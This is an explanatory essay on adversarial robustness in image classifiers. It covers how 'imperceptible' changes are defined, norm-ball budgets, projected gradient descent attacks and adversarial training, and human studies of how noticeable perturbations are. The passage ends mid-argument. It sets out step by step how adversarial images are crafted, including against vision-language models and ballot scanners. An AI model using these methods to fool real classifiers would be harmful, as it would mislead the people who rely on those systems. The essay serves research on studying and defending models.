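# Human perception as the standard for "the same input" in adversarial robustness, and what it teaches about specifying intended behaviour

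## What it means for two inputs to be the same

Adversarial robustness is the branch of machine learning that studies how well a model keeps giving right answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. The models are usually image classifiers, which take a picture and name what is in it. An input deliberately built to make a model give a wrong answer is called an *adversarial example*. In the most common kind, an attacker starts with a picture that the model names correctly and changes it so slightly that a person hardly sees a difference, but the model gives it a different name. Researchers count the second answer as a mistake because they consider the two pictures the same, and they have mostly relied on human perception to make that judgement.

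### A picture as a list of numbers

A computer stores a picture as a grid of pixels, and each pixel as one or more numbers for brightness. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection for testing classifiers, are 28 by 28 pixels, so each digit is a list of 784 numbers. A colour picture needs three numbers per pixel, so one of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072. Each number usually takes one of 256 values, which researchers often rescale to run from 0 to 1. A classifier is a mathematical function that takes such a list and returns one label from a fixed set. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets using pictures people have already labelled.

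Once pictures are lists of numbers, one can subtract one from another and measure the size of the difference. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used this to look for the smallest change that would flip a classifier's answer. Let *x* be the picture, *f* the classifier and *r* the *perturbation*, the change to the picture. They picked a wrong label *l* and searched for the shortest *r* such that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel of the new picture still between 0 and 1. The length of *r* is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Because the exact minimum is hard to find, they approximated it with a search that reduced both the size of *r* and a score for how far the network was from answering *l*.

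For every network and picture tested, the search produced a very similar picture that the network got wrong. In one set of examples, AlexNet had named the original photographs correctly but labelled all the altered versions "ostrich". The average change per pixel was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the usual 256-level scale.

Random changes did far less damage than changes chosen to cause errors. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of digits that people could hardly read them, the network still labelled about half correctly. It labelled none correctly when the changes were chosen to fool it, even though those changes were roughly a sixteenth of the size. Some of these deliberately altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely different examples, so a quirk of one training run could not explain the errors.

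### Why the changed answer counts as a mistake

The label "ostrich" is wrong only if the original and altered pictures show the same thing. Mathematically, they are two different lists of numbers, and a classifier must give different labels to some different lists to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues stated the premise that the pictures show the same thing twice. In their introduction, they wrote that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image", and later that tiny perturbations "do not normally change the underlying class". The second version is more careful because it includes "normally". It is a claim about how people see pictures, and it could be false for some pictures.

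The precision of an image file can justify treating two inputs as the same without appealing to human perception, but only when the differences are very small. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that an ordinary image file discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. If every pixel changes by less than that, the file could not have recorded the change, and a classifier has no good reason to react to it. For handwritten digits, however, the same paper allowed changes of 0.25 per pixel, about 64 times the precision of the file. A footnote justifies these larger changes on the grounds that a pixel in MNIST means roughly "ink" or "no ink", and that human observers can read the altered digits "without difficulty".

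Human perception is a natural standard for whether two inputs are the same. People invented the labels "panda" and "3", attached them to the training pictures, and are usually the ones who want to use the model's answers. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) criticised early definitions of an adversarial example for leaving people out. Those definitions required only that the model's answer change and that some computed distance between the two inputs stay under a limit. The paper added a third condition, that the *oracle*, meaning whatever process generates the correct labels for the task, give both inputs the same label. It also argued that the distance should follow the oracle's view of the task, since someone reading a digit ignores the background pixels. For photographs, the oracle is a group of people. For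 PDF files that may carry malicious code, the paper's example is a virtual machine that runs the file to find out what it does.

The *human oracle* is the label that people would give an input, treated as the correct answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) writes it as a function *O* defined on every possible list of numbers. Most such lists look like static, so *O* may also return "no valid label". The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) similarly uses an extra label, 0, for nonsensical inputs. Under the broad definition, an input *x*\* is an adversarial example if an attacker built it so that *f*(*x*\*) ≠ *O*(*x*\*).

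This definition does not refer to an original picture. *SoK* (2024), a survey that tries to organise the field's terms, uses "grounded" only for adversarial examples that start from a harmless input. Others are made without a starting input. For example, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes a noise-filled image, made by Nguyen and colleagues, that a network confidently labelled a television.

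A computer cannot evaluate *O*, and an attack may try thousands of candidate pictures, too many to show to a panel of people. According to Tramèr and colleagues, this is why researchers adopted a substitute, in which they start from a picture with a known label, permit only "small" changes, and assume that the label stays the same. When Tramèr and colleagues needed human labels themselves, they asked several people about each image and accepted a label only if more than 70% agreed. People also make mistakes on easy images. In an online experiment by Papernot and colleagues, 74 participants labelled unaltered MNIST digits and got 95.3% of them right.

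The same problem arises outside images, because every *specification* (a statement of what a system should do that is precise enough to train or test against) must determine which differences between inputs should not matter.

### Three readings of "the same"

When researchers write that two pictures are the same to a person, they may mean any of these:

- **Indistinguishable:** an observer who compares the two cannot tell them apart.
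- **Same label:** the observer gives both the same name, even if the difference between them is obvious.
- **Same content:** whatever matters for some purpose has survived the change.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make similar distinctions in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, where they sort attackers by what they are free to alter. To see how much the readings of "the same input" differ, suppose someone takes a photograph of a brown dog and makes three new pictures from it or to replace it.

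| New picture | Can an observer tell it from the original? | Still labelled "dog"? | Good for recognising this particular dog? | Good for judging its coat colour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photograph, each pixel one step brighter or darker | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same photograph, coat recoloured grey | Yes | Yes | Yes, by face and build | No |
| Photograph of a different brown dog | Yes | Yes | No | No, though the colour may happen to match |

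The recoloured dog and the different dog both keep the label, but both are distinguishable from the original. Whether the recoloured picture keeps the content depends on the purpose. The answers in the label column also depend on the list of labels. If the classifier has to name breeds, the different dog may well have a different label.

For most tasks a person can do by looking, an indistinguishable change preserves both label and content. An invisible watermark is an exception, because a change nobody sees can destroy it. But a change can also preserve the label or the content while being plainly visible, so some readings of "the same input" are much harder for a model to satisfy than others. Ignoring every indistinguishable change is a fairly modest requirement, whereas a model that ignores every change that preserves the human label must treat all pictures of dogs the way people do, which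 amounts to solving the whole classification problem.

Papers often treat different meanings of "the same input" as interchangeable. Papernot and colleagues, for example, wanted inputs "correctly classified (or not distinguishable) by humans". Their main attack on MNIST digits set selected pixels to full brightness, on average 32 of the 784, which leaves speckles around the digit. They then asked people whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. When the attack had altered at most 14.29% of the pixels, participants recognised 95% of the images as digits and named about 90% correctly. Above that level, correct naming fell to 71%. The paper concludes from this that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation". But participants were never asked whether they saw speckles, so the experiment is decent evidence that people still see the same digit and no evidence that the change was invisible.

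"Imperceptible" has since gained another meaning. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, found that discussions of adversarial examples with no numerical limit on the change were imprecise, and proposed a definition with one condition on the label and another on appearance. To meet the appearance condition, altered pictures must get nearly the same average score as untouched ones when people rate how modified each picture looks. The raters see each picture alone, so a dog convincingly recoloured grey could count as imperceptibly altered, because some dogs are grey, even though anyone who saw both photographs would spot the difference at once.

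All of these usages are current. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces its subject with a panda and an altered panda that look identical to the human eye. In medical imaging, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) notes that many applications require changes to be imperceptible as well as within a numerical limit. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) instead tests whether two images are the same for a stated purpose, largely regardless of whether the change is visible. Its method makes moderate pixel changes to the images in school exercises so that AI systems answer wrongly while students can still do the work. Three annotators compared 300 pairs of original and altered images and judged whether both held the same answerable content, and they could reply "unsure". In a second check, educators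 saw one version of each question and estimated how likely students were to choose the wrong answer that the alteration was meant to provoke. The estimates for the two versions differed by less than three percentage points on average, within the five-point margin that the researchers had set beforehand.

### How small a difference people notice

Indistinguishability is the reading that has been measured the longest. Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, have studied it since the nineteenth century. Their basic unit is the *just-noticeable difference*, the smallest change that an observer detects under given viewing conditions. DICOM's *Grayscale Standard Display Function* (2026), part of the technical standard for medical images, defines the term for a given target, given viewing conditions and an average observer. For its own measurements,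 it specifies a small striped square on a plain background.

A person who sees a faint difference on one trial may miss it on the next, so "just noticeable" also has to be defined by a detection rate. Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* that the usual rate is half of the time. They add that the threshold varies with display size, viewing distance, room lighting and testing method, and that no full definition is generally accepted. Gilmer and colleagues note that it also depends on how much time observers have and whether they are motivated to look for differences.

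One of two common kinds of test is *adjustment*, in which observers control the change themselves and stop when they can just see it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Localization of Just Noticeable Difference for Image Compression*, alternated a photograph with a compressed copy in the same spot on the screen, so that any difference showed up as flicker, and participants moved a slider until the flicker was barely visible. The method is quick, but each observer decides how similar is "similar enough", as *Dissecting the components of error in analogue report tasks* points out, so a cautious person and a bold one with equally good eyes will stop in different places. The instructions also affect where people stop. Chen and colleagues had participants click on three flickering spots as well, and most of their thresholds came out higher than those from an earlier study of the same 300 photographs,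 which they attributed to people pushing the slider further to have three spots to click on.

*Forced choice* takes that decision away from the observer, who sees two versions of a picture and must pick the more distorted one, guessing if necessary. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (Men, Lin and colleagues, 2021) places the just-noticeable difference at the level of distortion where 75% of the answers are correct. At that level, half of the observers see which version is worse and choose correctly, while the other half guess and are right half the time.

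The choice of procedure can raise a measured threshold by a third. In *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026) had 69 people look for faint grey circles on a checkerboard under four procedures, all on the same screen. Two traditional procedures counted only how often people reported circles that were there. The others mixed in many empty boards to catch people who reported circles that were not there. The average threshold was 33 grey levels under one of these and 44 under its traditional counterpart.

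Small differences also add up. Three versions of a photograph might each differ from the next by half a just-noticeable difference. Most viewers will miss either step, but half will notice the difference between the first and third versions, which are a full just-noticeable difference apart. So "indistinguishable" works only as a comparison with one fixed original. Unlike "same label", it can't sort pictures into groups whose members all count as the same.

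### Writing the standard into a threat model

A robustness experiment needs a standard of sameness that a program can check. Researchers put this standard into the *threat model*, which states what changes an attacker may make, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker's goal is. Papernot and colleagues describe goals that range from reducing the model's confidence to making it give one chosen input one chosen label. In their account, the attacker may know the whole network and its training data, or have only a collection of recorded inputs and outputs.

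The set of allowed changes should depend on human perception. If the set is too narrow, it leaves out changes that wouldn't affect how people label the input, and the model may still fail on those. If it is wide enough to let an attacker redraw a 3 as a 5, the test counts the correct answer, "5", as an error. The usual choice is a *norm ball*, which contains every picture within a fixed numerical distance of the original. This choice assumes that no change within that distance alters the label people would give. Wang and colleagues found this assumption implicit in most earlier work, and Tramèr and colleagues later stated it explicitly.

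## Norm balls and what people notice

To draw a norm ball, researchers need to put a single number on the size of a change, and nearly all of them take that number from one family of formulas. If the perturbation *r* alters the *n* values of a picture by *r*₁, *r*₂, … *r*ₙ, then for any positive number *p* its *p*-norm is

‖*r*‖ₚ = (|*r*₁|ᵖ + |*r*₂|ᵖ + … + |*r*ₙ|ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, this is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. With *p* = 2, it is the ordinary length that Szegedy and colleagues tried to make small. As *p* grows, the largest changes count for more, and the *infinity-norm* is the size of the largest change to any one value. The *0-norm* is the number of values that changed, regardless of how much, and does not come from the formula. Suppose an attacker raises one value by 3 steps, lowers another by 4 and leaves the rest alone. That change has a 0-norm of 2,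 a 1-norm of 7, a 2-norm of 5 and an infinity-norm of 4.

The *budget*, written ε (epsilon), is the largest distance from the original that the ball allows. Under the infinity-norm, an attacker may change every value by up to ε. Under the 2-norm, all the values share the budget, so a larger change to one leaves less for the others. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, has 3,072 values per picture, and its usual budgets are 8/255 in the infinity-norm and 0.5 in the 2-norm. An attacker with the 2-norm budget can change a single value by half its full range, or all of them by about 2.3/255 each. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a 2-norm of 1.74, more than three times the 2-norm budget. Neither ball contains the other, so a model can withstand every change in one and fail on changes in the other.

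### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make a network's average *loss* small, where the loss *L* is a number that is high when the network gives the right label a low score. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that objective:

min over θ of the average, over training pictures *x* with labels *y*, of [ max over ‖*r*‖ ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + *r*, *y*) ]

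The inner part finds the allowed change that worsens the network's performance most, and the outer part adjusts the network to do well despite that change. The formula pairs the altered picture *x* + *r* with *y*, the label someone gave the original. The objective therefore treats *y* as the right answer everywhere in the ball, which assumes that people would give every picture in the ball the same label.

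For a large network, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. The usual approximation is *projected gradient descent*, which, despite its name, climbs towards a higher loss when an attacker uses it. With an infinity-norm budget it works like this:

1. Start from the original picture or from a random point in the ball.
2. For every value in the picture, compute whether raising it slightly would increase or decrease the loss. These slopes are the gradient.
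3. Move every value by one small fixed step in whichever direction increases the loss.
4. Project the result back into the ball: reset any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value, and keep everything between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) trained on CIFAR-10 using ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. A value that starts at 100 on the 256-level scale goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if the loss keeps rising with it. The fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection puts it back at 108. If the slope then changes sign because other values have moved, it can come down again. An older attack by Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of the full size ε, which works well only if the slopes stay much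 the same across the ball.

*Adversarial training* runs this search during training and updates the network on the altered pictures it finds. In Redgrave and Czajka's results, an ordinary WideResNet, a common type of image network, labelled 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. It got 37.5% right when an attacker could change each value by 1/255, and none at 8/255. The same kind of network, trained adversarially, got 45.5% right at 8/255, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 83.9%.

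A model's *robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures it still gets right under attack. An attack can miss the worst change, so a measured robust accuracy may be too high but never too low. Results also depend on what the attacker knows. The CIFAR-10 network of Madry and colleagues was 46% accurate when the attacker could use the network's gradients, and 64% accurate when the attacker had to build the changes on a different network. To make scores harder to inflate, researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

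### Proofs about the whole ball

*Certified robustness* replaces the search with a proof that no change inside the ball can alter the model's answer. A simple example is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*, and answers "3" when *s* is positive and "5" when it is negative. If each value may move by at most ε, then *s* can move by at most ε(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|). It moves that far when every value changes by the full ε and all the changes push *s* in the same direction. If the sizes of the weights add up to 40 and a picture scores +5, no change with an infinity-norm below 5/40, or 0.125, can turn the answer into "5".

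A neural network stacks many such sums with simple non-linear steps between them. One way to prove that it is robust is to carry upper and lower bounds through every layer. This method uses the worst case at each layer, even when those worst cases could not all happen together, so it often certifies a smaller budget than the network can withstand.

The proof for the weighted sum works because the ball gives a limit, ε, that we can multiply by the weights. The description "every picture that looks the same to a person" gives no such number. A certificate covers only the ball, so its value depends on how well the ball matches the changes the user wants the model to ignore.

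RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, accepts models with robustness proofs but mostly ranks models by how well they perform under attack. Its maintainers say they focus on this because it is hard to tell defences that improve robustness from those that only make particular attacks fail.

### Where the budgets came from

Madry and colleagues used budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and both numbers became conventions. The MNIST budget has some logic to it, because a fully black pixel can rise no higher than 0.3 and a fully white one can fall no lower than 0.7, so rounding every pixel to the nearer extreme would undo the attack. This reasoning doesn't apply to photographs, where intermediate values matter. The CIFAR-10 budget is just a fairly small number, about 3% of the brightness range.

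Few papers have tried to justify their choice of measure by what people see. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. By its count, half of the 27 used norms because other papers did, 20% assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

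Norm balls are popular more for practical reasons than for their fit to human vision. In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (2020), Sen and colleagues attribute the choice largely to "mathematical convenience", and add that many researchers readily admit this. Returning a picture to an infinity-norm ball takes one clipping operation per value, which matters because adversarial training does it at every step for every training picture. A ball also has an exact boundary, which allows what Madry and colleagues call a "concrete security guarantee", a claim about every attack of a stated kind. Earlier defences had often dealt only with known attacks. Laboratories that use the same data, norm and budget can also compare results without coordinating.

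That last advantage has made robustness unusually easy to track. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the results of all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards:

| Pictures | Norm and budget | Models | Mean accuracy, unaltered pictures | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2-norm, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
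| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 categories) | infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed at 8/255 correctly labels 75.28% of the test pictures under attack and 93.6% of them unaltered. Madry and colleagues reached 46% under attack almost a decade earlier, but the best listed model still fails on about a quarter of a ten-category test when an attacker can change each pixel value by 3% of its range. The best ordinary classifiers correctly label 99.5% of the unaltered pictures, nearly six points more than the robust model. Bunzel complains that robustness papers rarely report this gap, although it is the accuracy a user would give up for the protection.

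Researchers who use a non-standard test can also report how much it changes the results. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks. It notes that its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's as a result.

Recent work follows the same rule, even on quite different systems. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses a limit of 8/255 unless otherwise stated. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) build a detector for attacks on the image-and-text model CLIP. They allow changes of up to 3/255 and state in their threat model that the altered picture keeps its original label. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran projected gradient descent on the image input of two models that answer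 questions about pictures, and described such perturbations as "often imperceptible".

In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who controls a ballot printer and adds noise to blank bubbles so that a classifier reads them as filled in. The noise should be too faint for voters to notice, so the researchers limited it with norm budgets. They tried several norms because a model that resists changes limited by one norm may not resist changes limited by another. On the computer, attacks limited by the 2-norm and the infinity-norm worked best. When the researchers printed and scanned 144,000 altered bubbles, attacks limited by the 1-norm or the 2-norm worked best, depending on the model, so testing only infinity-norm attacks on a computer would have missed the most effective printed attacks.

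### An edge and a change of brightness

Pixel norms compare two pictures position by position, regardless of which pixels are neighbours or what they depict together. Two simple changes to a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, illustrate the consequences.

Suppose the photograph shows a black wall next to a white one, with a vertical edge between them. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, one pixel in each row turns from white to black, and its three colour values go from 1 to 0. In the whole picture, 672 values change, each by the full range. Hardly anyone would see the difference without putting one picture on top of the other. Brightening every value by 8/255 in another photograph of the same size, one with no very bright areas, changes all 150,528 values by about 0.031 each.

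| | 0-norm | 1-norm | 2-norm | Infinity-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge moved by one pixel | 672 | 672 | 25.9 | 1 |
| Whole picture brightened by 8/255 | 150,528 | 4,722 | 12.2 | 0.031 |

The brightened picture is just inside the infinity-norm ball of budget 8/255, although the 2-norm of the change is about 12. Moving the edge produces the largest possible infinity-norm distance, so only a budget covering the full range would include that picture. The brightening is the bigger change by the 0-norm and the 1-norm, but the moved edge is bigger by the 2-norm and the infinity-norm.

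Much the same is true of real photographs. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) measured the changes in two CIFAR-sized pictures, one of a dog and one of a horse, after slight rotations and shifts that fooled a network but left the pictures looking similar. In both, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed. The changes had a 2-norm of at least 15.83 and an infinity-norm of at least 0.87, each about 30 times the usual budget. So a small norm is not *necessary* for two pictures to look alike, and a model that is perfectly robust within its norm ball can still fail on a slightly rotated picture.

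### Different pictures at a small distance

Sharif and colleagues then asked whether a small norm is *sufficient*, that is, whether any two pictures within the budget look alike. They had separate groups of people label the originals and the altered versions. If the groups disagreed about what a picture showed, the two versions could not have looked the same. The researchers did not ask people how similar two pictures were, because pictures can be similar in too many ways.

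They ran one study for each of three norms, with 399 participants in all. Some participants saw unaltered pictures. Others saw pictures that an attack had altered to fool a network while still looking like the originals. A further group saw pictures that were about equally far from the originals by the same norm, but which the researchers had designed to mislead people too. For the 0-norm, a member of the team did this by hand, redrawing MNIST digits in a photo editor with as few changed pixels as possible. For the 2-norm, they started the attack from a version of the picture at the chosen distance that had a low score on a computed measure of similarity to the original. For the infinity-norm, they ran projected gradient descent and lowered the same similarity score after each step. The last three columns give the average share of answers that matched the original label:

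| Norm | Pictures | Distance from the original | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-norm | MNIST digits | 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| 2-norm | CIFAR-10 photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Infinity-norm | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Changing about 35 of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit was enough to make almost everyone read a different digit, and people were nearly as confident about the redrawn digits as about the originals. Attacks in earlier work had changed about as many pixels. A norm ball that allows this many changes to an image of a 3 includes images that people would read as something else, so adversarial training would wrongly teach the model to label those images as 3s.

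The photograph results need more caution because the budgets were large. An infinity-norm of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times today's usual budget for CIFAR-10, and a 2-norm of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues looked for evidence of how large a 2-norm change could be before people noticed it, found none, and chose 6 themselves. They acknowledge that smaller budgets might make it impossible to fool people. Their experiment shows that a small distance does not, in principle, guarantee that people will read an image the same way, and that some budgets researchers had used were too generous. It does not show that people would misread photographs altered by 8/255. Correct labels also do not show that the changes were invisible, either in these photographs or in the speckled digits of Papernot and colleagues.

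### A test of every norm at once

Sen and colleagues measured how strong a change had to be for people to notice it, without fixing a budget in advance. They applied ten kinds of change to each of three 299-by-299-pixel photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants saw the original, pressed a key to strengthen the change step by step, and submitted the picture as soon as it looked just noticeably different. They could go back to the original at any time.

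The experiment ran online, so the researchers mixed in four checks, in which the picture stayed the same for 19 key presses and turned very noisy on the twentieth. Anyone who missed that change by more than two presses on any check was excluded. Of the 68 people who took part, 42 passed.

If people judged differences by some *p*-norm, each photograph would have a threshold, and people would notice any change whose norm reached it, whatever the change looked like. Testing this seems to require a separate experiment for every possible *p*. Sen and colleagues found a way around that. Suppose that a change affects exactly *s* values and moves each of them by the same amount *a*. Then the formula for the *p*-norm shrinks to

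‖*r*‖ₚ = *a* × *s*^(1/*p*)

If two such changes affect the same number of values, *s*, their norms are equal exactly when their strengths *a* are equal. This holds for every positive *p* and for the infinity-norm, which is just *a*. So if people used any of these norms, they would start to notice both changes at the same strength, and the researchers could predict this without knowing which norm people used or where the threshold lay.

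The researchers changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, scattered at random in one version and placed around the cat's eyes in another. The median participant noticed the scattered change at a strength of 62 steps out of 255, and the change around the eyes at 37. If the thresholds were really the same, the chance of so large a difference would be about one in 100,000. At equal strength, both changes have the same *p*-norm for every positive *p*, so none of these norms can explain the difference. The 0-norm also fails, because it is 288 for both changes at every strength and can't explain why people see nothing at a strength of 5 and something at 62.

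The eyes are only one source of the mismatch. On the panda photograph, people noticed a change to 288 red values at random pixels at a median strength of 57.5, but they noticed a change to all three colours of 96 random pixels, also 288 values, at 31. A change to a large square in the middle of the photograph became noticeable at 6 steps, whereas the same change to the whole photograph took 9.5. Changing more values by the same amount increases every *p*-norm with a positive, finite *p*, so by those norms people should have noticed the change to the whole photograph at a lower strength. Sen and colleagues suspect that people saw the outline of the square against the black and white fur.

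Even if no norm is exactly right, one might be close enough. For the 2020 version, Sen and colleagues took the median just-noticeable picture for each kind of change, measured its distance from the original, and divided the largest distance by the smallest. A measure that matched perception would give 1. The infinity-norm gave about 14 for each photograph, and the 3-norm gave 18 for the panda, 12 for the macaw and 11 for the cat. The 2-norm gave between 90 and 143. The 1-norm gave more than 46,000, largely because it adds up the changes to every value, and some changes affected a single red value while others affected the whole photograph. Other measures, including two that people had hoped would match perception better, did far worse than the 3-norm.

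When the 2019 paper instead pooled all the answers and compared how widely they scattered, the 3-norm, which hardly anyone uses, came out best. The infinity-norm, which nearly everyone uses, is among the better choices by the ratio test, but one barely visible change can still measure 14 times as large as another under it.

A budget of 8/255 excludes some changes that people don't notice and allows some that they do. When the researchers altered a small rectangle in the middle of the cat photograph, the typical participant noticed nothing until the strength reached 35, but the network began to classify the cat as a lynx at 20. Defences trained on the usual ball never see changes of strength 20 to 34 during training. On the panda photograph, the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues became noticeable at 4, so half of the permitted range is visible. Raising the budget to include the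 unnoticed changes to the cat would also allow more visible changes to the panda.

The study was limited to three photographs, and participants could compare against the original, which people checking pictures in real life often cannot do. As in any adjustment test, participants also decided for themselves when to stop. This matters less for the main comparison than for the individual thresholds, because the same 42 people judged both changes and a habit of stopping late would raise both thresholds.

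### Spotting altered pictures

In most real situations, a person sees one picture and has to judge whether something is wrong with it. Redgrave and Czajka tested this with 330 people, using bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Each participant judged 50 pictures, which were ten photographs in five versions: unaltered, and attacked with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Participants had seen examples beforehand, including one at 8/255.

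People mostly missed the weakest changes, but they identified more than half of the altered pictures at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful, and that robustness to smaller changes deserves more attention. The set-up favoured detection, because participants knew what to look for, four out of five pictures were altered, and the same bird appeared repeatedly, which made comparison possible. Someone who glances at one picture with no reason for suspicion would surely be less likely to notice a change. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the habit of calling 8/255 imperceptible, at least for photographs of this size.

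Attacks with the same norm budget can differ in how noticeable their changes are. In a small study, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, showed ten people 40 pictures each, ten from each of four attacks, all with an infinity-norm budget of 16/255. They told participants that half of the pictures were altered, though all 40 were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Participants picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another, and 30% and 32% from the remaining two.

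These figures show that people found some attacks far more conspicuous than others at the same budget. They are not detection rates, because the instructions forced the average to be 50%. Attacks with the same budget can differ in this way because the infinity-norm measures only the largest change to any value. One attack may change nearly every pixel by the maximum amount and another only a few, and a pattern may be easy to see against a clear sky but hard to see against foliage.

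Zhao and colleagues also measured detection rates for one of the two less conspicuous attacks. Participants judged 25 altered and 25 untouched pictures one at a time. They identified 42% of the altered ones at a budget of 16/255 and 27% at 8/255, and they seldom suspected the untouched ones. In the other study, participants caught more than 80% of the altered pictures at the same 8/255 budget. The photographs, attacks and instructions all differed between the two studies, so no single cause explains the gap, and no one could have predicted it from the budget alone.

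## Small changes that alter the right answer

A model should change its answer when an altered picture shows something new, as the digits that Sharif and colleagues redrew by hand did. A model that has learned to ignore every change in the norm ball won't. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, described this as the counterpart of the usual failure. They built an image classifier whose layers discard no information, so it can run backwards. Its final layer holds one score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, along with many other values that don't affect the answer. They combined the scores from one photograph with the other values from a second photograph, then ran the network backwards to get a picture. The result looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the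 first.

A gradient search produced similar pictures for an ordinary network, so the reversible design was not the cause. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the standard training loss. Once a few features are enough to predict the labels, that loss does not train the network to use the rest of what people see.

### Two kinds of error

Those changes had no size limit. Tramèr and colleagues added one because the attack is trivial without it. Given an 8, an attacker could use any unaltered picture of another digit that the model misreads as an 8. Their definitions start from a picture *x* that the model labels correctly, so that *f*(*x*) = *O*(*x*), and a second picture *x*\* within distance ε of *x*.

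- **Sensitivity adversarial example:** *f*(*x*\*) ≠ *f*(*x*). The model's answer changes, and the definition assumes that the human label does not.
- **Invariance adversarial example:** *f*(*x*\*) = *f*(*x*), but *O*(*x*\*) ≠ *O*(*x*), and *O*(*x*\*) is a valid label. People now see something else and the model's answer stays the same.

Adversarial training and robustness proofs address only sensitivity. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out that a classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly robust in that sense, even though its answer stays the same when it should change.

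### Why no budget avoids both

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the human oracle *O* if every picture *x* is closer to all pictures with the same label than to any picture with a different label. In symbols, if *O*(*x*₁) = *O*(*x*) and *O*(*x*₂) ≠ *O*(*x*), then dist(*x*, *x*₁) < dist(*x*, *x*₂).

The pixel norm of a change is often a poor guide to whether the change alters the right answer. In a 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues altered a photograph of a tennis ball in two ways. Adding nearly invisible noise to the whole picture produced a change with a 2-norm of 24.3, while replacing the ball with a strawberry produced a slightly smaller one, 23.2.

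Let ε\*(*x*) be the size of the smallest change that gives *x* a different valid label, and let *x*₂ be the picture which that change produces. If the distance is misaligned around *x*, some picture *x*₁ lies further away than *x*₂ and still has the original label. Anyone choosing a budget ε then has two options:

- With ε below ε\*(*x*), the ball leaves out *x*₂, but it leaves out *x*₁ as well. The model may get *x*₁ wrong, because its robustness does not extend that far.
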